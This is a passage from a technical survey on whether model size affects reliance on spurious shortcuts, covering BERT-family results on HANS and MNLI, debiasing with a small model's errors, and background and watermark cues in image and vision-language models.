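| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 90.3% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 82.1% |

A HANS score of 50% could come from guessing or from answering "entailment" every time. The smallest model's score comes from the word-overlap shortcut. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) reports separate scores on the two halves of HANS for a BERT of the same size. It got 99.8% of pairs right in the half where word overlap gives the correct answer and 0.4% in the half where it does not. BERT-base scored 98.1% and 26.7%, so it also followed the shortcut most of the time.

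From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, accuracy rises by 13 to 15 points on MNLI but by no more than two on HANS. This apparent threshold may be partly due to the scoring. If one model gives "entailment" a probability of 99% on a counterexample and a better one gives it 60%, both are marked wrong, so gradual improvement does not affect the score until another label becomes the most probable.

The model size at which scores jump also depends on the training program. The large jump comes between BERT-base and BERT-large with the Hugging Face trainer, but between BERT-medium and BERT-base with the researchers' own program. BERT-base's scores differ by 15 points between the two programs, even though the model's design is the same. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that batch size, the number of examples per training step, may explain why results from their program varied more between runs. They also found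 that good HANS scores required longer fine-tuning, which barely changed the larger models' accuracy on MNLI.

Parameter count cannot fully explain the differences in HANS scores, because ALBERT-base has about as many parameters as BERT-mini and scores 15 to 17 points higher. ALBERT reuses parameters across layers, which reduces storage but not computation. ALBERT-base has 12 layers, the same as BERT-base, and scores about as well as BERT-base on MNLI. What a model learns in pretraining also matters, since RoBERTa-base roughly equals BERT-large on HANS with little more than a third of the parameters.

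### What the smallest model gets wrong

Sanh and colleagues categorized 1,000 MNLI training pairs that the 4-million-parameter model got wrong with high confidence. The model labeled 46% of them "contradiction", and nearly all of those had a negation word in the hypothesis. It labeled another 51% "entailment", and in most of those the two sentences shared at least five words. In one such pair, the premise is that conservatives concede the possible need for a safety net, and the hypothesis is that Democrats do. Of all the errors, 86% fit one of the two known shortcuts.

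These counts are suggestive, but they have no comparison group. The researchers did not report how often negation and high overlap occur among the pairs the model got right, or among BERT-base's confident errors.

A second test used a planted shortcut. The researchers put a digit in front of the hypothesis in 20,000 training pairs: 0 for contradiction, 1 for entailment and 2 for neutral. The digit named the correct label with a chosen probability and a wrong label otherwise. As that probability rose, the small model's accuracy on test pairs with an uninformative digit fell, reaching 0% when the digit had been right in 90% of the training pairs. (Sanh and colleagues describe the test digits as random, but a model that follows a random digit would be right about a third of the time. A score of 0% suggests that the test digits always named a wrong label.)

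BERT-base also lost accuracy under ordinary training as the digit became more reliable, so the larger model also relies on a shortcut when it is strong enough. The planted digit is therefore better evidence that small models use shortcuts than that large models avoid them.

### Using a small model's errors to train a larger one

If a small model's confident errors come mostly from shortcuts, researchers can use them to find counterexamples in the training data without knowing the shortcut in advance. Sanh and colleagues used this approach to train BERT-base with the product-of-experts method.

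First, they fine-tune the small model on MNLI in the ordinary way and then keep its parameters fixed. Next, they run both models on each training pair and add their raw scores for each label j:

$$e_j = w_j + m_j,$$

where w is the small model's score and m the main model's. Adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling them, which gives the method its name. Training then changes only the main model, so as to make the combined prediction correct. Finally, they discard the small model and use the main model alone.

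The effect is easiest to see with two labels, where each model gives a single score that is positive if it favours the correct label. The strength of the training signal to the main model is

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,w+m}}.$$

The table shows this signal for an undecided main model (m = 0) and for one that is already confident and correct (m = 4).

| Small model | w | Signal at m = 0 | Signal at m = 4 |
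|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Confident and wrong | −4 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The middle row matches ordinary training. On a typical pair that the shortcut solves, the small model already supplies the answer, so the main model gets little training signal. On a counterexample, the signal is about 55 times as strong when the main model's prediction is still uncertain, and it stays substantial even after the main model gets the pair right. Training therefore pushes the main model strongly toward learning whatever distinguishes the counterexamples and only weakly toward learning the shortcut.

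On the HANS pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer, this raised BERT-base's accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4%. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the other half of HANS and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI. Average accuracy on HANS therefore rose by only about six points, from 62.4% to 68.8%. A version that also included some ordinary training lost less accuracy, scoring 83.3% on MNLI and 94.5% on the other half of HANS, but it reached only 41.4% on the pairs where overlap gives the wrong answer. Neither version changed accuracy by more than a point on the hard part of MNLI, where a hypothesis-only classifier fails. Accuracy on a question-answering test with distracting sentences rose by only one to three points.

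The method works only if the small model is weak enough. When Sanh and colleagues used the 41-million-parameter BERT-medium as the small model, the main model scored 97% on the pairs where overlap misleads, but 3% on the other half of HANS and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing among three labels. BERT-medium solves most of MNLI, so combining it with the main model removes much of the training signal for learning the task itself. BERT-medium's remaining errors pushed the main model towards a rule that is nearly the opposite of the shortcut and no better.

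### Shortcut preference or lack of skill

The HANS results have two possible explanations. A small model may rely on the shortcut even though it could learn the intended rule, or it may be unable to learn the rule from these data, so that the shortcut is the best it can do. BERT-tiny gets about 67% of MNLI right, against 84% for BERT-base, so limited ability could account for much of the difference between them on HANS.

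Without pretraining, a large model can do as badly on MNLI and HANS as a small pretrained one. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) trained a BERT-base on MNLI from random starting values. The model scored 67.9% on MNLI and 49.9% on HANS, almost the same as the pretrained BERT-tiny, although it has 25 times as many parameters.

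MNLI accuracy does not fully determine HANS accuracy either. Bhargava and colleagues also tried adapters, small trainable modules inserted into a pretrained model whose parameters stay fixed. RoBERTa-base with adapters scored 86.3% on MNLI, about a point below full fine-tuning, but only 57.2% on HANS, compared with 73.1% for full fine-tuning. This was a single run, but BERT-large similarly lost about one point on MNLI and 15 on HANS.

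The fairest test of size would compare a small and a large model that are equally accurate on the task. The nearest case in the table is ALBERT-base and BERT-base, which have almost the same MNLI accuracy. ALBERT does as well as BERT on HANS with one training program and 13 points better with the other. Since ALBERT-base does as much computation as BERT-base, this comparison isolates the effect of storing fewer parameters, but not of having fewer or narrower layers. The experiments so far are therefore stronger evidence that the smallest BERTs fail on counterexamples than that being small makes a model more likely to rely on shortcuts.

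### Counterexamples and training time

Better models still have to learn the intended rule from something. Tu and colleagues traced the gains to rare training pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut. They found 727 MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the answer is not entailment. That is about 0.2% of the data. (The makers of HANS had counted 261, presumably with a stricter definition.)

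To test whether these pairs mattered, they ranked all the non-entailment pairs by overlap and removed more and more from the top of the list. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, as badly as models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large scored slightly higher. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause such a drop. Since 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, the models had probably been learning from pairs with high but incomplete overlap as well as from the 727.

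The gains were also largest where counterexamples were most common. About 85% of the 727 pairs contradict the broadest shortcut, in which the shared words may appear in any order. BERT-base scored 75.8% on the part of HANS that tests this shortcut, but 59.1% on the part about complete grammatical units and 52.7% on the part about unbroken strings of words.

Counterexamples take longer to learn, as the theory of gradient descent would predict. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, its overall MNLI accuracy stopped rising after about five epochs (passes through the training data), while its accuracy on high-overlap counterexamples rose until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when overall accuracy levels off, or after the usual three or four epochs, will therefore stop too early.

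Small models may therefore need only more training. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) compares base and large models after one and six epochs on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, and reports the median of six runs. In the table, "agrees" refers to pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, and "misleads" to pairs where it gives the wrong one.

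| Model | Agrees, 1 epoch | Misleads, 1 epoch | Agrees, 6 epochs | Misleads, 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 97.3% | 3.6% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 91.1% | 27.6% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4% | 9.7% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8% | 81.4% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

For RoBERTa, longer training removes most of the difference between the model sizes. After six epochs, the base model performs close to the level the large model reached after one, and it loses almost no accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut works. Accuracy on MNLI rose by no more than 1.5 points for any model, so the change would hardly show on an ordinary test.

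For BERT-base, however, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pairs, which Bandel and colleagues used to measure reliance on the shortcut, fell from 93.7 points to 18.5. By that measure, the shortcut had almost disappeared. But the average of the two accuracies rose only from about 50% to 53%, so the model went from consistently following a wrong rule to something close to guessing. BERT-large did improve, with its average rising from about 59% to 75%.

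Longer training made little difference, however, when Bandel and colleagues trained ELECTRA, another BERT-type model, to decide whether a text contains the answer to a question. On questions where word overlap is misleading, the base model scored about 54% and the large one about 71%, and five more epochs added only a point to each.

They suspect that the large models' advantage comes from pretraining. Large and small models predicted common kinds of sentence about equally well, but on improbable sentences, the large model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15% lower for BERT and 33% lower for RoBERTa. A model that has learned more from rare text might also learn more from rare counterexamples, though the experiment did not test this directly.

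An experiment by Bhargava and colleagues is consistent with this idea. They first trained models on some easy MNLI pairs, then added pairs on which the model had low confidence. RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS at about 25% of the training data, but lost its HANS performance after another 13%. They found no point at which BERT-base did well on both. The larger model could make better use of a small informative sample, although it still returned to the shortcut after training on further biased data.

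Size helps much less when the counterexamples are harder to learn from. PAWS is a challenge set of question pairs that contain the same words in a different order, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Tu and colleagues trained models to recognise paraphrases on Quora Question Pairs, whose 364,000 pairs include 247 counterexamples of this kind. On PAWS, BERT-base scored 36.1%, BERT-large 40.1%, RoBERTa-base 42.6% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%. BERT-base without pretraining scored 40.6%, so neither size nor pretraining made much difference.

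The researchers then fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set. The models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are more than twice as long and have more complicated grammar. Because HANS is generated from a few templates, a few hundred counterexamples may be enough for it but far too few for PAWS. A size advantage on HANS therefore doesn't establish a general result about shortcuts.

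### Variation between training runs

Comparisons between model sizes also have to account for random variation between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final classification layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads ranged from 5% to 55%.

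Accuracy varied even more on some constructions. Accuracy in recognising that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor" ranged from 0% to 66% across runs, with a mean of 19%. When the premise was a passive sentence, as in the example of the doctor and the actor, accuracy was consistently low, with no run above 4%.

In a single run, BERT-base can therefore appear either to have partly overcome the shortcut or to depend on it completely. The smallest models hardly vary between runs because they always follow the shortcut. In Bhargava and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation for BERT-tiny was at most 0.02 points. The difference between BERT-tiny and BERT-large is thus too large to be due to chance, but where BERT-base falls remains uncertain.

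Differences in training procedure add to the variation. On the lexical-overlap part of HANS, BERT-base averaged about 53% after six epochs in Bandel and colleagues' experiments, about 62% over the 100 runs, and 76% in Tu and colleagues' experiments. That range is wider than many of the differences between model sizes.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent scores for BERT-base are also inconsistent. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, reported 52% on HANS over ten runs, with the model answering "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, also found 52%. *DBR* (2025) lists 62.4% for the same model and 64% to 69% for a range of debiasing methods. A method's apparent gain can therefore be several points or more than 15, depending on the baseline.

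Encoders like BERT do much better at a similar size when they are better pretrained. Ravuru and Srivastava measured 74.5% for RoBERTa-base. They also tested which features each model used. They had the 2024 large language model GPT-4o edit suspected shortcuts out of MNLI sentence pairs without changing how the two sentences' meanings were related. If the edit lowered the tested model's probability for the label associated with a shortcut, the model had been using that shortcut. Of ten suspected features, BERT-base used nine and RoBERTa-base used six. Three features associated with contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa.

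The advantage did not carry over to detecting toxic comments, where the spurious feature is the mention of a group, such as a religious or ethnic minority. RoBERTa-base had a worst-group accuracy of 55.7%, slightly below BERT-base's 59.0%. Better pretraining seems to help models with grammar more than it helps them avoid associating identity with toxicity.

Among larger encoders, *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) reports 79.1% on HANS for DeBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. Its models trained for up to 25 epochs, so this score is not directly comparable with scores after the usual three or four.

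Large general models can reach about the same level without any fine-tuning. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o the sentence pairs with instructions but no examples. It scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS, almost the same as RoBERTa-large in Bhargava and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4o is out of date, so its scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

In the same study, GPT-4o scored 30 points higher than BERT-base on HANS, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size because the two models were also trained differently. BERT-base was trained for the task on MNLI, where the overlap shortcut often gives the right answer. A large model that is only given instructions has had no such task-specific training, though its pretraining data may have included similar examples, and it can pick up shortcuts from examples in its prompt.

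Larger models do not clearly rely less on shortcuts when fine-tuned on very little inference data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) fine-tuned seven language models with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on 32 examples from SNLI, MNLI's predecessor, and tested them on HANS. They scored between 50% and 57%, and the 30-billion-parameter OPT model did worse than the 13-billion one. However, two of the seven models had barely learned the task, with SNLI accuracies under 60% where guessing gives 50%, so for them a score near 50% on HANS may reflect guessing instead of the shortcut.

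A model can also score higher on HANS without getting better at judging entailment. When Min and colleagues added a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning to GPT-4o's prompt, its HANS accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, but its MNLI accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. The representations exaggerated small differences between sentences, so the model rejected entailment more often, even when it held.

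Newer tests remove information from ordinary test pairs instead of using templates. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deletes all the nouns or all the verbs and measures how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remains. A model that still does well may be relying on cues mostly unrelated to the full meaning, although the remaining words can also contain legitimate evidence.

When nouns were removed from MNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 56% for GPT-4o, 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 36% for Mistral Large 3. This would be consistent with the small model relying more on shortcuts. On RTE, a smaller inference dataset, the order partly reversed, with RoBERTa keeping 19% and GPT-4o 48%. On the adversarially written ANLI dataset, a larger RoBERTa and the three general models all kept between 23% and 26%. The large models also tended to give one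 answer more often when words were missing. GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the MNLI pairs without nouns, up from 38%, and correcting for this reduced its measured loss of accuracy from 28.2 points to 20.9.

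## Image models of different sizes and background cues

Two well-known results differ on how an image model's size affects its performance on rare groups, mostly because the models were trained towards different objectives. In one, larger models did worse on the rare groups of Waterbirds and CelebA. In the other, larger models never did worse and sometimes did better.

### When larger models do worse on rare groups

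In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied upweighting, a method that makes errors on rare groups count for more. If a share p of the training examples belongs to group g, each example in that group gets the weight 1/p, and training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{p_{g_i}}\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

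When all four groups in Waterbirds have the same total weight in training, an error on a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as an error on a landbird on land. Predicting the bird type from the background is wrong for two of the four groups, so the weighted training error of that rule is 50% instead of 5%. Developers can use this method only if they know the group of every training example.

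For Waterbirds, the researchers took a pretrained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, and kept it fixed. They computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its output features and trained a simple classifier on these. Worst-group error (100% minus worst-group accuracy) was lowest with 90 random features, at 26.6%, and was at least 42.4% in models large enough to fit every training image. For CelebA, the researchers widened a ten-layer ResNet, and worst-group error rose from 25.6% in the narrowest version to over 60% in the versions that fitted all the training data. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets, so a test that measured only average error would have favoured the larger models.

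The large models correctly classified every training image of a waterbird on land, but did worst on new images of the same kind. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising, meaning that the model fits individual examples using details that do not recur in new images.

A small model cannot memorise many images. Upweighting gives the background rule a high training loss, so training pushes the small model towards a rule that works for all four groups. A large model can reach zero training error by classifying by the bird and memorising the images in which the bird is hard to recognise, or by classifying by the background and memorising the counterexamples. Gradient descent tends to end at the solution with the smallest weights, and every memorised example requires extra weight, so it favours the rule that leaves fewer examples to memorise.

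Suppose the background is always clear but the bird is unclear in 10% of the 4,795 training images. Classifying by the bird leaves about 480 images to memorise, while classifying by the background leaves only the 240 counterexamples. The large model therefore relies on the background. If 20% of the images were counterexamples, classifying by the background would leave 959 to memorise, so classifying by the bird would require less memorisation.

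Upweighting cannot change this choice in a model that fits all the training data, because neither solution makes any training errors. For a linear model that can separate the training classes, the final classifier is the same with or without the weights.

The researchers proved a version of this account for a linear model with one intended feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that serve only for memorising. With n training examples, m of them counterexamples, the squared size of the weights satisfies

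$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}}\rVert^2 \le c_1 + c_2\,m, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{intended}}\rVert^2 \ge c_3\,n,$$

where the c's are constants. The cost of the shortcut grows only with the number of counterexamples, while the cost of the intended rule grows with the whole dataset. When at most one example in 2,001 is a counterexample and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the intended one, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A model without the noise features can stay below one quarter.

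This explanation implies that discarding ordinary examples should help, because a model that uses the intended rule then has fewer examples to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large model trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data with upweighting. Larger models also did better than smaller ones on the balanced data. A strong penalty on large weights, which prevents the model from fitting every training example, also reduced the harm from size, removing it on Waterbirds but not on CelebA.

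In these experiments, "small" means small relative to the training set. A mobile network with a few million parameters can easily memorise 4,795 images, so most small task models would count as large here. The result therefore suggests that upweighting alone may fail for small task models too, and is not evidence that they resist shortcuts.

### Size under ordinary training

Few developers have group labels, so in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied how model size affects worst-group error under ordinary training, which does not require them. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of network, including MobileNet, which is designed for phones, and trained each network until it fitted nearly all its training data. Worst-group error did not rise with size in any of their comparisons.

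On Waterbirds, worst-group error fell steadily as pretrained networks grew. The paper reports an 18.39% drop from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 but does not make clear whether this means percentage points or a share of ResNet-18's error. It also reports a worst-group error of 60.5% for ordinary training on this dataset. If that was ResNet-18's error, ResNet-152 would still misclassify 42% of the worst group's images on the first reading and 49% on the second.

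Model size made no clear difference on CelebA, either for blond hair or for a second task with lipstick as the label and earrings as the spurious feature. It also made no clear difference on any dataset for networks trained from random initial weights.

The results for language were similar. On MNLI, the worst group consists of entailment pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis. Larger BERTs made fewer errors on this group only if they were pretrained. This agrees with the HANS results, where a BERT-base without pretraining did no better than the smallest pretrained model.

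Pham and colleagues also repeated the random-feature experiment without upweighting, which helps to reconcile the two papers.

| Experiment | Training objective | What grew | Effect on worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Rare groups upweighted | Random features on a fixed ResNet-18 | Rose from 26.6% to at least 42.4% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Ordinary | Random features on a fixed ResNet-18 | Poor at every size, 44% or so |
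| Pham and colleagues, Waterbirds | Ordinary | Random features on a fixed ResNet-18 | Fell, then levelled off near 50% |
| Pham and colleagues, Waterbirds | Ordinary | Depth or width of a pretrained network | Fell |
| Pham and colleagues, Waterbirds | Ordinary | Depth or width of a network without pretraining | Little change |
| Pham and colleagues, CelebA | Ordinary | Depth or width of a pretrained network | Little change |

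Most of the conflict comes from the difference in training objectives. Upweighting pushes a small model to learn the intended feature, but a larger model loses this benefit once it can memorise the upweighted examples. Ordinary training doesn't push a small model this way, because relying on the background already gives it a low average error.

Pretraining explains the gains. In the random-feature experiments, every model took its input from the same ResNet-18, so a larger model could memorise more but had no better information about the bird. A pretrained ResNet-152 has learned different features from a pretrained ResNet-18 and probably represents birds better. Without pretraining, a larger network has to learn what a waterbird looks like from the same few thousand images as a smaller one.

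These effects of size are modest compared with the effect of the training method. Pham and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 39.5% for their own ordinary training and 84.6% for earlier work that used group labels to minimise the error of the worst-performing group.

### The size of the pretraining set

If pretraining explains why larger models do better, the pretraining data should matter too. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) compares three sizes of vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. One set of models was pretrained on ImageNet-1k, about 1.3 million labelled photographs, and the other on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times as large. The table gives worst-group accuracy after fine-tuning on Waterbirds.

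| Model size | Approximate parameters | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 6M | 71.7% | 41.8% |
| Small | 22M | 85.5% | 46.7% |
| Base | 86M | 89.3% | 44.6% |

The base model beats the tiny one by almost 18 points when both are pretrained on the larger dataset. With the smaller dataset, they differ by under three points and the middle size does best. The tiny model pretrained on the larger dataset beats the base model pretrained on the smaller one by 27 points. The training recipes also differ between the two groups of models, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference. ImageNet-21k also contains many more pictures of birds, which would help on Waterbirds without making a model more resistant to shortcuts in general.

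*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found a similar pattern across pretrained networks. Many had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% on Waterbirds, with little relation to their average accuracy. A large convolutional network pretrained on the bigger ImageNet reached 88.9%, close to the best transformer in the table, so the advantage does not require a transformer.

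On CelebA, the same three transformers with ImageNet-21k pretraining had worst-group accuracies of 88.6%, 91.5% and 94.1%, in order of size. The tiny model's result varied by almost four points between runs, so this is weak evidence of a trend. All three scores are far above the 58.4% that Pham and colleagues report for ordinary training, which suggests the two papers set up the task differently.

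### Swapping the background

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) covers a wider range of objects and backgrounds than Waterbirds. It groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and pastes each cut-out object onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions contain the same cutting errors, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much the model depends on a matching background.

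| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Background of the same class | Background of a random class | Difference | Background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v3 | 67.9% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 15.7% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 17.8% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 20.7% |
| DPN-92 | 80.0% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 20.6% |

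The two small networks, MobileNet and EfficientNet-b0, depend on the background the most. They also have the lowest accuracy on both versions.

EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 differ by less than half a percentage point in ImageNet accuracy, so they nearly provide the comparison of equally accurate models that the HANS experiments lacked. EfficientNet-b0 has about 5 million parameters and ResNet-50 has about 26 million. Swapping the background lowers the smaller network's accuracy by twice as much. The two networks also differ in design and training, so this pair alone cannot isolate the effect of size.

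Among the three large networks, having more parameters does not mean depending less on the background. Wide ResNet-50, a wider version of ResNet-50, loses more than the original. When Xiao and colleagues trained networks directly on the nine classes, this order reversed, with Wide ResNet-50 losing 12.6 points and ResNet-50 losing 14.3. ShuffleNet, another mobile design, lost 17.3 points. AlexNet, an old network with more parameters than ResNet-50, lost the most, at 22.0 points.

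The last column of the table gives accuracy on images with the object removed and the space filled with background, where guessing would score 11%. The larger networks are better at naming the class from the background alone, yet a wrong background misleads them less. They have learned more about both backgrounds and objects, and they give more weight to the object when the two disagree. They would therefore rank as more biased on a test of what information a model contains, even though they rank as less biased on a test of how it decides.

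A carefully chosen background can easily mislead even ResNet-50. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network trained on the nine classes predict the background's class. Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points.

ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50 both relied more on the background when trained on the nine classes alone than when trained on the full ImageNet. In follow-up experiments by Xiao and colleagues, finer classes reduced the loss by only 2.3 points, and more images of the same classes barely changed it. They left open why training on the full ImageNet helps.

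### Separating the shortcut from lack of skill

A small network may do badly on images of ducks on grass because it relies on the background or because it is poor at recognising ducks. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, fine-tuned each of four pretrained networks twice on the same task, once with a spurious feature that was unrelated to the label and once with the feature matching the label in all but a fraction of a percent of the training images. They measured both models' error on test images in which the feature was uninformative.

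| Network | Birds, balanced training | Birds, skewed training | Hair colour, balanced training | Hair colour, skewed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 2.0% | 19.9% | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| VGG-11 | 2.5% | 25.3% | 6.0% | 21.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1% | 18.2% | 5.9% | 19.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8% | 10.9% | 5.8% | 20.8% |

DeiT-Ti, a vision transformer with about 6 million parameters, classifies 98% of the birds correctly when the background is uninformative. It can therefore learn the intended rule, so nearly all of its 19.9% error after skewed training comes from the shortcut. This result is stronger evidence than the HANS results, where the smallest BERTs were also much worse at the task.

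The four networks also respond differently to the same skew. ConvNeXt-T is the largest, with about 29 million parameters, and makes about half as many errors as DeiT-Ti after skewed training. But it is a newer design, and ResNet-18, which has twice as many parameters as DeiT-Ti, does only slightly better than it. On hair colour, though, the four networks are within two points of one another. Like the CelebA results of Pham and colleagues, this suggests that a better network does not help with every shortcut.

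The type of shortcut mattered even more in a third task, in which the researchers blended a handwritten digit into the corner of small photographs as a hint to the label. After skewed training with a strong digit, error ranged from 11.6% for ConvNeXt-T to 52.4% for VGG-11. With a fainter digit, error was 5.4% for ConvNeXt-T and 29.2% for VGG-11.

### Watermarks

Researchers choose the shortcut in most of these tests, but ImageNet also contains one that went unnoticed for years. Some of its photographs of cartons have Chinese watermarks, and networks learned to associate the watermark with the class. *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that watermarks affect many other classes too and that every ImageNet network in the study was sensitive to them.

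*A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023) measures the effect with ImageNet-W, a copy of the ImageNet test set with watermarked images. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, although the objects were still visible. The paper found that the watermark affected nearly every modern vision model, whatever its training set, design or type of supervision. This included large models with broader training. Methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on another, so a good score on a single test such as Waterbirds can be misleading.

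Broader pretraining can even introduce a shortcut. *SwordBench* (2026) adds watermarks that name a different class, such as "church", to images. These mislead CLIP and SigLIP, two general models trained to match images with text. The paper suggests that DINOv2, a general model trained only on images, did not learn to use written hints. However, *SwordBench* first fine-tuned the models on images marked with the correct class name to make them more sensitive to the watermarks, so pretraining is not the only cause.

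### Large vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. Waterbirds and CelebA are of limited use for testing them, because these datasets are difficult mainly when a model is trained on their skewed data, and vision-language models can answer without that training. Newer tests are designed to detect cues that the models learned from their own pretraining data.

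*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for background cues. For each object, the language model GPT-4 proposes up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a street for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly each cue is present. The researchers ask the tested model whether it sees the object, using three wordings, and compare its answers on the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs. They use photographs with the object to measure recognition and photographs without it to measure false reports. The table gives averages over the object classes of COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

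| Model | Object recognised, cue present | Object recognised, cue absent | False report, cue present | False report, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Every model missed more objects when their usual surroundings were absent, and reported far more nonexistent objects when those surroundings were present. LLaVA, for example, tended to report a bird when the image contained a bird feeder. Qwen3.5, released in 2026 and the newest of the five models, did better than the older Qwen2-VL on COCO but worse on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, where it lost 13.8 points without the cue, compared with 6.7 for Qwen2-VL.

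These differences are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers report the cue with the biggest effect for each object and model, and picking the largest of many noisy differences exaggerates it. They did, however, check their results against random rankings. They also caution against using the results to rank the models directly.

Instructions did little to narrow the gap in recognition, even when Hosseini and colleagues told the models which cue was the most misleading. They also trained simple classifiers on the output of the image encoder, before any language is involved. These classifiers had a gap of about six points, similar to that of the full Qwen2-VL on the same images, so at least some of the reliance on cues comes from the visual features.

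Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started instead from real mistakes, collecting 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They then used GPT-4o and human reviewers to find the errors that a spurious cue could explain. In one example, someone holds an umbrella in sunshine and the model says that it is raining. For each candidate cue, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without, and kept the cue only if it lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in one of three leading models. This left 124 cues.

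The best of 15 models scored 51.5% on the generated images with a cue, compared with 40.7% for guessing. All 15 models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Three pairs of related models show the effect of size.

| Smaller and larger model | Misleading cue, smaller | Misleading cue, larger | Ordinary questions, smaller | Ordinary questions, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
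| Llama-3.2, 11B and 90B | 42.6% | 38.1% | 73.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 32B | 42.8% | 42.4% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 23.4% | 47.0% | 73.6% | 82.7% |

The larger Llama is better on ordinary questions but worse when a cue is misleading, and the two Qwen models hardly differ. Only GPT-4o clearly beats its smaller version, but OpenAI has not published the sizes of those two models, and their training may also differ. Within this range, larger models are not reliably better at resisting misleading cues. Neither paper tested a small classifier trained for one task on the same images, so neither shows whether general models rely on such cues less than small task models. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

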